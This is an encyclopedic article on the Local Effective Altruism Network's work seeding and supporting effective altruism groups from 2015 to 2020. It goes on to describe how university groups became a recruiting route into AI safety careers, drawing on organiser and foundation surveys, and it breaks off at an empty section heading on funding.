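# The Local Effective Altruism Network and the route from effective altruism groups into AI safety

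## What was LEAN, and what did it do?

The Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN) was a small project that started and supported effective altruism groups around the world from 2015 to 2020. It was part of .impact, a volunteer collective, and then of its successor, Rethink Charity. Such groups, especially those at universities, later became a common way into AI safety, which includes research, policy and other work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

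Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and to act on them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a non-profit that helps grow and maintain the movement. The contents page of CEA's *EA Handbook* gives a fair idea of the movement's early interests. It lists an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer on our duties to distant strangers, then sections on judging charities and choosing a career.

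EA groups bring these ideas to people in person. A local group serves a city or region, and a university group serves students. Each group is run by an organiser, who in LEAN's time was usually an unpaid volunteer. In *2017 LEAN Impact Assessment*, Herzig and Moss (2018) tried to measure what groups achieved by asking organisers about events held, newcomers reached, pledges to give to charity, career decisions and money raised. Many groups also run reading programmes, often called fellowships, in which members discuss EA topics over several weeks.

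AI risk is one of EA's causes because of how the movement compares problems. Someone who asks how many lives are at stake, including those of people not yet born, will give great weight to anything that could end human life, even if it is unlikely. This concern predates LEAN. In *The High Impact Network (THINK)*, Arnold (2012) wrote that new technologies might radically improve lives or destroy life as we know it, and named the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, among those studying the problem. A reader advised Arnold's network to drop existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) from its website to attract a broader audience. Someone replied on the network's behalf that this would defeat much of the point.

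Still, many committed people put other causes first. One was Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), a co-founder of .impact. In *Four Organizations EAs Should Fully Fund for 2018*, Wildeford (2017) divided $42,500 between global health, animal welfare and EA community building. When asked about AI, Wildeford thought it could plausibly be the better cause but did not know the field well enough to recommend projects in it. Carl Shulman, who did some work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied that the best opportunities for extra money were in reducing existential risk.

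### From THINK to LEAN

Arnold's network, The High Impact Network (THINK), launched in August 2012 and coordinated new EA groups before LEAN did. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, explained in *Introducing THINK* (2012) that THINK would help people anywhere to set up meetups, while 80,000 Hours concentrated on online content, individual advice and events at three universities. THINK's volunteers wrote ready-made "modules" for new organisers. According to a listing at Tulane University, chapters met weekly, and a meeting usually combined a discussion topic, a related activity and some free time to talk.

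Arnold reported that THINK had 20 meetups about to launch and was in talks about 30 more, with about 30 volunteers and six directors giving a combined 170 hours a week. THINK had emailed around a thousand students who were already active in charity or student groups. One reader doubted that 20 serious groups were ready, and the reply conceded that the 50 or so prospects ranged from possible to very strong. THINK ended up smaller than planned. According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, it had about 25 volunteers and a presence on about a dozen US campuses over its first two years or so. Activity then declined, and LEAN inherited the chapters. The source for this account is a private communication from Mark Lee, THINK's leader.

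Hurford started .impact with Ozzie Gooen in the summer of 2013 because the effective altruism movement had uses for people's money and careers but none for their spare time. *What has .impact done so far?* counted 25 projects worked on and eight launched. Hurford later wrote that the case for .impact in 2014 had rested almost entirely on its unrealised potential. Fewer people volunteered than expected, and many projects were never completed. During 2015 .impact moved to a set of "focus projects", for which its leaders chose the work and looked for paid staff. LEAN was by far the biggest of these projects.

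LEAN grew out of a recruitment drive by Tom Ash, who at first doubted that local outreach was worth much. Sam Hilton, another EA, argued otherwise, and Ash decided to test the idea quickly and cheaply. Hilton also put Ash in touch with THINK, which let Ash take over organising new meetups. On 21 February 2015, Ash announced contacts in 52 places, mostly cities, in *Creating a local effective altruist presence* (Ash, 2015). LEAN was publicly introduced under its own name on 8 November.

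Accounts of when LEAN began differ, mostly because they refer to different events:

- **2013.** Richenda Herzig, who became LEAN's manager in March 2017, traced it to a grassroots initiative that emerged in 2013. This fits the founding of .impact.
- **2014.** A few months later, in *Local Group Support Overview* (2017), Herzig wrote that Ash originally set LEAN up in 2014. The post ties that year to no particular event. It does fit Ash's work on the online directory that LEAN came to rely on: the EA Forum's *EA Hub* page dates Ash's post on personal profiles to October 2014 and the one on a map of people and groups to January 2015.
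- **2015.** Trzesimiech (2019), in *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019*, dated the launch to 2015, the year of both the recruitment drive and the public introduction.

The last date is the most useful for LEAN's work with groups. Some later summaries also credit LEAN with earlier work, such as the first survey of the movement in 2014, which makes the project look older than its group work.

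### How seeding worked

LEAN used "seeding" to mean recruiting someone to start a group where none existed. Ash began by talking to a great many existing EA contacts around the world. Later the team searched more systematically by contacting registered EAs in places with no known group.

The second step was to ask the recruit only to be someone whom others nearby could contact, perhaps for a coffee or just an exchange of emails. LEAN called this a "presence". Ash reasoned from past experience that a modest commitment would be easier to keep up than a full programme of meetings. A presence could be a single person. Ash's list included one in Beijing, which existed before the drive, where the contact was Ash's brother.

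Next, LEAN put the contact on a public list and map of EA groups so that curious strangers could find them. Finally, it encouraged the contact to hold a meetup. At first, these could be occasional social meetups, held as often as people liked. Ash hoped some presences would attract more people and grow into full groups. LEAN could then help with a website, a Facebook page and further activities such as fundraisers.

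The method relied on Ash's view that the message of EA often "clicked" only after a fair amount of conversation in person. A commenter objected that, on some accounts, people either take to EA at once or never do. Ash replied that there were three kinds of people: some hold the ideas before they hear of EA, some are sceptical and almost never come round, and some are receptive but need to talk it through. Only the third kind needs a local contact to be won over, and Ash guessed that they were fewer than the first. Ash accepted that this reduces the value of seeding, although people who are already convinced might still learn of better charities through the network.

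A second objection came from an organiser who replied to Herzig's 2017 update. They had found a local group in a "dilapidated" state the year before, felt responsible for running it, and mostly failed to get help until some time in 2017. They argued that neither LEAN nor CEA should seed groups without making sure that each had mentoring and a motivated leader. This is one person's experience, but it shows a weakness in asking for so little at the start, because someone who volunteers only to answer emails has not committed to running a group. The organiser expected things to improve now that LEAN had full-time staff.

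### Services, money and staff

Much of LEAN's day-to-day help was technical. It registered web domains, hosted group websites, supplied email addresses and paid for accounts on Meetup, a site for finding local events. When an organiser left, LEAN oversaw the transfer of the group's email address and online profiles to a successor. Herzig and Moss explained that these services could make a small group look professional and saved volunteers the cost and trouble of arranging them. They were also cheap, since three groups could share one Meetup subscription. By Trzesimiech's count at the end of 2018, LEAN was hosting 17 custom websites and paying for 64 domains, more than 120 mailboxes and 51 Meetup groups. These are LEAN's own figures for what it supplied, and they do not measure how many people a website or mailbox reached.

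Other services connected organisers with one another, though not all ran continuously. LEAN published eleven issues of a newsletter for organisers between 2015 and May 2016, then stopped until it relaunched the newsletter with other EA organisations in 2017. CEA piloted a mentoring programme in late 2015. LEAN revived it in 2017, and it had nine pairs of mentors and organisers by the time of Herzig and Moss's report. There were also group calls, individual advice and fundraising campaigns that any group could join, such as Living on Less.

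The EA Hub was a website that brought much of this together, with profiles of individual EAs, the map of people and groups, a register of donations and a wiki. It also helped LEAN find recruits and make new presences visible. According to Hurford's review of 2015, it had over 3,500 profiles and over 200 local groups.

In 2018 LEAN added a site of written guides for organisers, partly because organisers had asked for them in its survey. A commenter on the announcement, *Introducing EA Resources by LEAN*, was surprised to find their own report on a student fundraising campaign on the site. They no longer wanted to recommend such campaigns, because they thought a group's real advantage lay in building a community. LEAN replied that many on its side agreed that, barring exceptional opportunities, groups did better by influencing careers and filling talent gaps than by raising money. The commenter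 also worried that the site overlapped with CEA's own materials. LEAN had discussed this with CEA, and they had decided that two perspectives were better than one.

This work had little funding. From April 2015 a few large donors covered the living costs of several part-time team members, and from July they also paid for half of Ash's time. For 2016, the first year in which .impact raised money for its operations, it had a budget of $67,000 from 25 donors for all its projects. By comparison, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising 2017* (2016) put the Centre's 2016 spending at about £1.33 million, with 23 full-time-equivalent staff.

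In May 2017 .impact merged with Students for High-Impact Charity, a project for secondary schools, to form Rethink Charity. Barnett, its executive director, announced that Herzig, who had worked on LEAN part-time under Ash, would manage it full-time. (Barnett also called Ash a co-founder of .impact, but Hurford's account names only Hurford and Gooen.) LEAN was one of Rethink Charity's three priorities at the merger. But by September, *Donor Briefing 09/2017* (2017) said that the schools project and a service for passing on donations were now the best uses of Rethink Charity's time, and that LEAN's future depended on an assessment still under way.

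LEAN continued after the assessment and sought $164,500 for 2018, much more than .impact's entire budget two years earlier. Wildeford recommended that donors fund it but warned of a "substantial risk" that it would not prove cost-effective. Wildeford, whom Barnett had listed as one of the charity's board members, was a sympathetic source.

### The 2019 handover

On 30 March 2019 Trzesimiech, by then LEAN's manager, announced that LEAN would stop supporting groups directly. CEA took over the organisers' newsletter, day-to-day advice, and organisers' Facebook and Slack forums. LEAN kept its research and technology work, including surveys of the movement, the EA Hub, and, for the time being, websites and mailboxes for groups. CEA gave it $50,000 towards this narrower programme.

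Trzesimiech said that groups were becoming more professional and now needed money and coordination more than the help LEAN had offered to small groups of volunteers. CEA had begun making community building grants of $5,000 to $100,000, was holding retreats for organisers, and had expanded its groups team from one person to three. LEAN saw no point in duplicating this work. The explanation is plausible, though it comes from an organisation announcing a grant from the body that was taking over its work. Money may have mattered too, since a month earlier Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 02/2019* (2019) had described most of the charity's projects as short of funds.

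The rebuilt EA Hub opened to the public in April 2019. By the end of December it had just over 700 profiles, and about 2,000 former users had yet to reactivate their accounts, according to *EA Hub's new features* (2019). LEAN was still adding to the Hub and the guides in September 2019, but Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 05/2020* (2020) no longer listed it among the charity's projects. The briefing mentioned that the charity was winding down some of its projects. Rethink Charity still hosted the Hub, with support from CEA. Catherine Low, who had managed the guides at Rethink Charity during 2019, had become a contractor for CEA. The EA Forum's entry on LEAN gives 2020 as LEAN's final year and the year CEA took over the resource site.

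CEA later moved the guides to a website of its own, which Tan and McCurdy (2022) announced in January 2022 in *Launching the EA Groups Resource Centre*. A new volunteer team had taken on the Hub in 2020, but the team stopped developing it after a funder turned them down, mainly because CEA was planning similar features. *The EA Hub is retiring* (2024) set the closing date at 6 October 2024 and sent users to a directory on the EA Forum. CEA has since ended or passed on the non-financial help that came with its community building grants, according to its post *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (2026).

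## How many groups did LEAN start, and did its help make a difference?

LEAN and .impact published several totals for the groups they had started or helped. The totals rise and then fall, mainly because the people counting used different definitions of a group and of starting one.

| Date | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 52 | Places with a new contact person |
| November 2015 | 80 | Groups seeded |
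| 2016 | 155 | Groups seeded, out of about 300 in LEAN's database |
| 2017 | Over 350 | Groups LEAN was supporting |
| Mid-2017 | Over 200 | Groups and presences LEAN had initiated or facilitated |
| March 2019 | Over 100 | Groups seeded since LEAN began |

The 52 were "presences", each of which needed only one person. Ash's list in *Creating a local effective altruist presence* had 55 entries after an update on 7 March, including three contacts who were already there. Some entries were single universities, such as Cornell, and others were whole countries, such as India and Russia. By November, Ash (2015), in *(Publicly) Introducing the Local Effective Altruism Network*, was calling the results of this recruitment "groups". He described some of the 80 as "already quite active", so the rest presumably were not. According to .impact's *EA projects update* (2015), the team spent part of that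 October deleting the Facebook pages, Hub pages and email forwarders of presences it had merged.

The 2016 total is the most informative because .impact broke it down. Of about 300 groups in the database, LEAN had seeded 155. Another 57 had contacted LEAN or responded to its offer of help on the EA Hub. Nearly 90 fit neither description. Some groups in the database had hundreds of members, and others had a single organiser acting as a point of contact.

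Adding the 155 to the 57 gives 212, which may be the source of the "over 200" in *Local Group Support Overview*. If so, about a quarter of those groups had organisers who came to LEAN themselves. Earlier in 2017, Richenda Herzig had put the number of groups LEAN supported at 350. The year before, .impact had estimated that there were 300 to 400 groups worldwide, so LEAN was counting nearly every known group as one it supported. Its services included a public directory and email addresses for every group, so a group could count as supported after receiving very little help.

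By 2019 the reported number of groups LEAN had seeded had fallen to "over 100". In *Local Effective Altruism Network’s New Focus for 2019*, Trzesimiech described seeding as setting up websites and Facebook groups and giving organisers continuing help. This involves more than asking someone to answer emails, so a stricter definition could explain the lower number. The number could also be a cautious round figure.

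### How many survived?

None of these totals separates the groups that lasted from those that did not. The organisations involved knew about this gap. *Local EA Groups* (2016), a plan shared by LEAN, CEA and the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF, which supported groups in German-speaking countries), included a review of seeding. Giving What We Can, a part of CEA that promotes a pledge to give to charity, had seeded its own groups in summer 2015 and planned to email them all, with weekly reminders, and count how many replied.

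Probably more than half of the roughly 300 entries in the 2016 database were not active groups four years later, based on a rough estimate from later surveys. LEAN and the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019) asked organisers of 176 groups when their groups had started. They found rapid growth in 2015 and then about 30 new groups a year. Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020* covered 222 groups, about 95% of the active groups then known, and found the same steady rate since 2015. At that rate, 90 to 120 of the 222 groups would have been founded from 2017 onwards, leaving 100 to 130 old enough to have been in the 2016 database.

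This calculation covers the whole database, and the groups LEAN seeded may have done better or worse than the rest. A group that restarted under new organisers might also have reported a later founding date. Still, the total LEAN said it had seeded nearly doubled between November 2015 and the 2016 update, and the surveys show no matching jump in lasting groups founded in 2016. An analyst later said, when discussing the 2020 results, that there was little sign of groups closing from one survey year to the next. Both findings could hold if most losses came early, among presences that never became groups and so never appeared in a survey.

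The burst of new groups in 2015 fits LEAN's recruitment drive. Later closures cannot explain it, because the surveys counted only groups that were still active and so undercounted those founded in the early years. But Giving What We Can was also helping to start groups in 2015, and the published figures do not link founding dates to who prompted the founders.

LEAN and Rethink Priorities were unsure why growth then levelled off. One possibility was that EAs had run out of easy places to start groups, since only 81 cities had five or more respondents in the 2019 survey of the movement. Another was that the movement had become more sceptical of mass outreach. The researchers knew several organisers and would-be organisers who had wondered whether starting a group would be good for EA. There was also some evidence that general interest in EA had declined.

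The number of groups grew after LEAN had gone, which counts against the idea that places for new ones had run out, at least at universities. CEA's census, *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023), counted 362 known active groups in January 2023, up from 233 in late 2020. The number of university groups had roughly doubled. CEA thought the main reasons were more funding and its own University Group Accelerator Program, which 76 groups had joined. CEA was judging its own programme, which is a reason for caution about its explanation but not about the growth itself.

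### What organisers reported

In 2016, .impact ran the first survey of organisers so that LEAN could learn what groups needed, and 101 groups responded. .impact warned that enthusiastic groups were more likely to answer, that organisers might exaggerate, and that it had not defined a "regular" participant. The largest 30% of groups had more than twice as many regular participants as the other 70% combined. Organisers' written answers suggested that groups often shut down because people lacked motivation or time.

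The 2017 Local Group Survey was more thorough. LEAN wrote it with CEA and EAF, sent it to every organiser on record, and advertised it in newsletters and Facebook groups. After blank, duplicate and unusable entries were removed, the survey had answers from 98 organisers, each speaking for one group, and 194 other respondents. Of the organisers, 56 ran local groups and 37 ran university groups.

The median group had 10 members, but a few large groups raised the mean to 50. The groups reported 4,280 members in total, more than half of them in the three largest groups and almost 78% in the ten largest. Some of this concentration comes from how organisers counted members. The largest group reported the size of its Facebook group, over 1,300, although only 160 people had been to more than one of its events.

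Most groups (58%) were also less than two years old. When LEAN asked whether the group would continue after its current organisers left, 30 of 89 respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Organisers were somewhat more hopeful in 2019, when 58% put the chance above 50%. University organisers were more confident than those in cities, which is surprising given how quickly students graduate. LEAN and Rethink Priorities noted that this could just be optimism, since they had no measure of how many groups closed.

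LEAN also used the 2017 survey to add up what groups had achieved:

- Nearly 6,000 people with little or no knowledge of EA had attended an event in the past year.
- Organisers credited their groups with 617 people becoming actively committed to EA.
- They also credited them with 227.5 pledges to give to charity and about $704,000 in private donations that would not otherwise have happened.
- They expected 517.5 members to choose careers on the basis of EA thinking, with a median of 4 per group.

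The career figure needs the most care. It is a forecast, because LEAN asked organisers how many current members they expected to choose such careers, and many of those members may not yet have chosen anything. LEAN also did not ask what members would have done without the group, though it did for pledges and donations. The mean was 7.29, which implies that about 71 groups answered, and one of them reported 50.

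LEAN did not break down these career decisions by cause, so the number of members who planned to work on AI safety is unknown. In the 2019 survey, organisers expected 1,236 members to choose EA careers, including those already in them, but this figure was not broken down by cause either. The survey did ask which causes groups' engaged members favoured. In groups where all or nearly all of them shared a priority, it was most often global poverty or the long-term future. The long-term future includes AI safety but is much wider, and members don't necessarily work on the cause they favour, so these answers can't be used to count AI safety careers.

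The 2016 results of .impact's survey give some indication of what groups spent their time on. That year, 65 groups had run events on global poverty, but only 33 had run events connected with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation. Someone who worked on Giving Games, events at which participants decide which charity receives a donation, cited these counts in a comment on the results while raising money for Giving Games.

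### How organisers rated the help

LEAN reported high ratings for most kinds of support in 2017. Of those who answered, 94% called practical support and new ideas useful or very useful. The figure was 83% for written guides, 78% for personal feedback, just over 70% for technical support and 54% for group calls. It was 31% for the new mentoring programme, though most organisers had no experience of mentoring and gave it a neutral score.

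These percentages are weaker evidence about LEAN's help than they seem. Most of the questions were like "how useful is it to receive practical support?", and an organiser could answer "very" without having received any from LEAN. At least 49 of the organisers asked to rate the newsletter were not receiving it. When LEAN asked about a group's own experience, the answers were more mixed. Only 39 organisers answered a question about whether their website made a real difference to outreach, and a slim majority said that it did. Estimates of the extra attendance from using Meetup ranged from nothing to 100%, with a median of 15%. LEAN concluded that its technical services were very valuable to a few groups and of little or no use to many others. It continued them because it thought the benefit to those few groups was worth it, and because organisers would probably have had to pay for the services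 and do the work themselves if it stopped.

The survey also asked organisers more directly which outside help had been most useful. They could choose more than one organisation, and 39 chose CEA, 22 chose LEAN, 22 chose EAF and 21 chose 80,000 Hours. LEAN acknowledged that the results might favour it because it had sent out the survey. Even so, it came well behind CEA and only tied with EAF, which supported groups in one language region while LEAN worked worldwide. But organisers often could not say which organisation had provided which service, so some of LEAN's work may have been credited to others, and some of theirs to LEAN.

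The interviews show more clearly how LEAN could matter. LEAN selected about 70 organisers from a mix of countries, group types and affiliations, and interviewed the 31 who agreed. Some declined because they were uncomfortable answering questions about their group's progress, so struggling groups are probably under-represented. LEAN's own staff did the interviews, which would have made it awkward for organisers to say that its help was useless.

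Several interviewees still described specific benefits. One said that the first two members of their group found them through their EA Hub profile. Another, in a country where they knew of fewer than ten people who identified as EAs, said they would have been "starting with nothing" without LEAN's introductions. Organisers also noticed that more people replied when they wrote from an official-looking email address than from Gmail.

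Organisers also told LEAN where its help fell short. One had a very good conversation with LEAN but could not act on much of the advice, because they were running the group alone and had run out of motivation. Another said that offers of help came only after the first year, when the hardest part was over. Newcomers did not know whether to write to CEA, EAF or LEAN. Interviewees most often asked for money, which they also named as the outside help that had done most for their groups, but LEAN had little to give.

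### Why LEAN could not measure its effect

LEAN wanted to know how much its services improved groups' performance, but called this "all but impossible" to identify. It would have had to show both that a service, such as a website, changed how a group performed and that the group changed what its members did. Many other things also affect how groups perform and what members do. A member who takes a giving pledge may have been to meetings, read a book, attended a conference and talked to effective altruists online, and may not know which of these led to the pledge.

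LEAN considered four ways round the problem:

- It could choose at random which groups to help. But there were few groups and they differed greatly, so the two sets might not be comparable. Guides and other online resources were open to everyone anyway. Organisers who were refused help might lose heart, or build their own websites, and either reaction would distort the comparison.
- It could compare each group before and after receiving help. This works for something narrow, such as replies to emails, but over a year too many other things change.
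- It could compare groups supported by LEAN with groups supported by CEA. Hardly any groups had help from only one of them.
- It could use the survey of the wider movement to compare EAs who belonged to groups with those who did not. But more motivated people may be more likely to join a group, and people outside groups may live in isolated places. Even a clean result would only have shown the value of groups, and not of LEAN's help to them.

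These are good reasons to doubt that LEAN could have run a convincing trial of websites or advice, but they are weaker for seeding groups. LEAN could have listed places with no group, recruited contacts in a random half, and checked a year later which places had regular meetings. This would not have discouraged existing organisers, because those places had none. Even without a comparison group, LEAN could have measured a survival rate by following up the presences it did recruit.

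### Were founders or support the bottleneck?

Without such evidence, people argued from experience. In 2016 .impact's new executive director, Georgie, concluded from the organiser survey that most of the impact came from the largest groups, and that groups were at risk of closing because their organisers were lonely. LEAN would therefore help medium-sized city groups become large. For people running groups alone, it would look for a co-organiser or act as one remotely.

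A commenter asked why LEAN would help the lonely organisers, and suggested that if large groups produced most of the impact, LEAN could concentrate on those and seed new groups mainly to see which grew. Georgie replied that, judging by the groups LEAN had seeded, most would die out without encouragement and guidance, and argued that helping less promising groups would make the movement more welcoming and diverse.

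The commenter was not persuaded, since a larger group can welcome more people. They thought a lasting group needs a dedicated and skilled founder, then a small core of committed members, a reliable way to attract more, and finally a way to hand over to a new leader. In their view the founder matters most, because a group is worth more to each member as it grows, so the second person is much harder to recruit than the twentieth. They suspected that outside organisations could do little to make founders more capable. If so, they thought, LEAN should look for excellent founders and not try to keep weak groups going. Georgie thought the two of them did not disagree much, and they continued the discussion on Skype.

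Georgie gave no figures for how many seeded groups had died, with or without help. If the claim was right, it is also a reason not to assume that all 155 seeded groups lasted. Later evidence partly supports the commenter. In 2019, the most common reason organisers gave for why their group might not continue was that they could not find motivated or suitable people to take over. The interviewee who could not use LEAN's advice had a similar problem.

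But groups' prospects depended on more than their founders. EA London started in 2013, and in 2014 its social events drew about five people every other month. It had a full-time paid organiser from 2016, and by the end of 2017 it was getting slightly more than 50. LEAN did not attribute all of this growth to the organiser, and a salary is far more help than LEAN usually gave. LEAN also argued that small groups might still be the better investment. In its hypothetical example, using $500 worth of staff time to help a small group produce three extra pledges, worth $10,000 each, could be better than trying to get a few more from a group that already produced 100.

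The organiser who had taken over a dilapidated group wanted both a motivated leader and mentoring from the start, but in at least one case much less was enough. In a comment on *Neglected EA Regions* (Nash 2020), cafelow recalled finding a Facebook group for Christchurch, New Zealand, that LEAN had set up in 2014 or 2015. They were suspicious at first because the administrators and most of the members were not from Christchurch. But they found a couple of other interested people through it, and the city had had a "small but thriving" group ever since. Without the page, cafelow thought, they might have started much later or not at all.

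Christchurch was on Ash's 2015 list, so in this case a seeded presence became a lasting group. It also suggests that the 2016 argument had left out capable founders who need only a small push. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit doubted that good founders would benefit from such pages. Kulveit was talking mainly about taking EA into new countries and cultures, where a poorly prepared founder could do harm. Kulveit thought that having to track down other EAs was sometimes a useful obstacle.

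## How did effective altruism groups become a way into AI safety?

The Christchurch page only had to bring a few interested people together. Getting from a group to a job in AI safety usually takes several more steps, and by the early 2020s students at a number of universities were taking much the same ones.

### The steps from a group to a job

A student first hears of a group from a friend, a mailing list or someone handing out free books, and then joins a reading programme. Many groups have used AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, first put together in January 2021. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Four to six participants met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. The topics ranged from how machine learning works to careers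 in AI safety.

People who stay in these groups tend to make friends who take AI risk seriously. They may then go to a retreat or conference, meet people who already work in the field, and apply for a training fellowship such as MATS. In MATS, which Stanford students founded, newcomers do research under a mentor. Some fellows go on to full-time jobs.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, collected career stories in 2026 that mostly fit this pattern. In one of them, Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours online before university, then joined Oxford's EA group and helped run its programmes. Brewer became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends from the group who were already interested in it. Someone in the group suggested a summer research fellowship, which led to a second fellowship in AI governance and then a job at Open Philanthropy.

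Adam Kaufman came to AI safety through an AI safety group. Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At university he joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team and made most of his close friends there. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Kaufman later did MATS at Redwood and took time off from his degree to keep working there.

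Brewer was already looking for career advice, and Kaufman already found the idea of superintelligence alarming. Their groups gave them someone to talk things through with, as Ash had hoped a local contact would do for people who were receptive but unpersuaded. The foundation picked people whose work it valued, because it wanted to encourage others to run such programmes, and Brewer is on its staff. Their stories therefore explain how the route works, but we can't infer from them how many people drop out along the way.

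### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy had tried to measure such influences more systematically between September and November 2020. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation aimed to make better grants to the people it wanted to support and to increase the number of such people.

The survey was open only to people the foundation invited. The foundation asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building to recommend people with especially promising careers. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. The foundation also wanted people whose prospects had risen since mid-2017. It invited 242 people and offered each $200, and 217 replied. Rose guessed that the survey took them about three hours. Rose also noted that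 some of the advisers worked at organisations covered by the survey.

Respondents rated 34 influences, including organisations, books and local groups, on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Each answer had a numerical value, such as −1 for "slightly hindered" and 3 for "helped", and someone who ticked both contributed the average, 1. An influence's "impact points" were the sum of these values.

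Rose also calculated a weighted version, multiplying each rating by the respondent's weight before adding them up. Advisers set the weights by guessing how much good each respondent's career would do, so one respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger, and Rose stressed how uncertain they all were.

Of the respondents, 155 had had some contact with a group, and between them they mentioned 66 groups. Open Philanthropy read their written answers to work out which group each person meant, and adjusted eight of the 155 ratings where the rest of the answer suggested a different one. The points were very unevenly spread:

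| Groups | Share of groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

These are shares only of the points that went to groups. Groups and discussion platforms together accounted for 10–20% of the impact that respondents reported across the 34 influences, while organisations accounted for 60–70%. But when respondents named the most important factors in their own words, they mentioned EA groups far more often than any other item on the list.

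The concentration at four universities partly reflects who took the survey. Open Philanthropy found that 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the 15 top-ranked universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 survey of the wider movement, so groups at those universities would have scored well even if they were no better than groups elsewhere. The four leading groups were also older than many of the others. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, so some of the benefit came from running a group rather than attending one.

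The survey also mainly reached people who had stayed on the path, so it captured little about people whom groups had put off. Respondents described their own lives to a foundation that knew who they were and might fund them. They worked on several kinds of catastrophic risk, or on building the EA community, so the points don't measure entry into AI safety alone. Rose thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, when separate AI safety groups were still rare, so the results are mostly about EA groups.

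### The 2023 survey

The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023 and asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours and 38 named an EA conference. Only six named MATS, which was still new.

This is the best single figure for how much university groups matter, but it has many of the same weaknesses. The foundation was again choosing the respondents, who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and partly evaluating its own grants. Staff used their judgement to sort the free-text answers into categories. The published results put all university groups in one category, so they don't separate EA groups from AI safety groups. People who named a group as a major influence might also have done the same thing without it.

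Even so, the survey has been widely used. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites its finding that over 60% of respondents named a specific project of this kind among their main influences. It concludes that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment and training, although the rise of language models also drew people in. 80,000 Hours receives money from the foundation and came second in the survey, so it is not neutral. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, still relied on the 2023 survey in July 2026. Newer evidence comes mainly from programmes tracing their own participants.

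### From reading programme to separate club

Many AI safety groups began as reading programmes inside EA groups. Within about a year of starting, Georgia Tech's EA group had more than 35 people in AGI Safety Fundamentals. A commenter on *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups* said that the Georgia Tech organisers were considering a separate AI safety club, and that EA groups at Oxford and MIT had already started theirs. Another commenter agreed that AI safety organisations could use more qualified people but doubted that general university groups were the best way to provide them.

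In 2022 an organiser counted 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, and raised the count to about 30 in November. Most of the original 16 were EA groups rather than separate AI safety clubs.

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in 2022, after a semester in which students had given out *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and held reading groups and weekly dinners. Its founders wrote individually to people they knew were interested, and nearly all of them joined. Meetings lasted two hours and included dinner, and members spent about half the time reading papers silently so that everyone was ready to discuss them. After three months the group had more than 15 active members. Nearly all were seriously considering careers in AI safety, but the group had only admitted people who were already considering one.

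That autumn the Harvard team and its counterpart, MIT AI Alignment, opened their introductory programme to many more students. Over 230 applied, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending towards the end of term. More people dropped out at MIT, where the programme had started later and had no office. The organisers realised that many participants had left before reaching the recent technical research, which was a favourite of those who stayed.

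The two groups also matched 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats for 85 people, including guests from Redwood, OpenAI and Anthropic. After each retreat, several participants said they were significantly more likely to pursue AI safety or related work, though these were only stated intentions. Over a dozen organisers each worked more than ten hours a week, and several worked close to full-time. Few of the groups LEAN had supported had nearly as much organiser time.

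### Why organisers separated from EA

The Harvard organisers wanted a "bigger tent", where students could join because they found the technical problems interesting, without first accepting EA's arguments about doing the most good. A club with AI in its name was also easier to explain to computer science students, who might not see what effective altruism had to do with their subject.

An organiser who had run Stanford's EA group and then helped set up MIT's AI safety group made a broader case in 2023. At MIT, AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes for a similar amount of outreach. They had also attracted around two dozen students with research experience or top results in international competitions, while EA programmes had attracted very few. Graduate students and professors were more interested too. Paying for offices and organisers' salaries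 looked less odd when the club did not describe itself as altruistic.

EA's reputation had also suffered since FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. But the organiser thought that the collapse had affected students less than expected, and that many of them just saw it as an example of crypto going wrong.

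The MIT comparison counts applications rather than careers. The organiser acknowledged that AI safety groups had a short record, and that many of the people they expected to have the most impact had come to AI through EA. A commenter added that EA members often stay involved for years, and nobody yet knew whether members of AI safety groups would too. In a companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, McCurdy pointed out that EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety. An excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group, so organisers should consider which kind they would run well.

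The AI safety groups were also not fully separate from the EA groups, despite their different names. A July 2023 Washington Post article, republished by the Anchorage Daily News, described how Gabriel Mukobi joined Stanford's EA club while mainly concerned about animal welfare, came to take AI risk seriously, and helped to start Stanford AI Alignment in 2022. Mukobi's email advertising the new group's seminar did not mention EA, so students could have signed up without knowing about the connection.

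### Who pays for the groups

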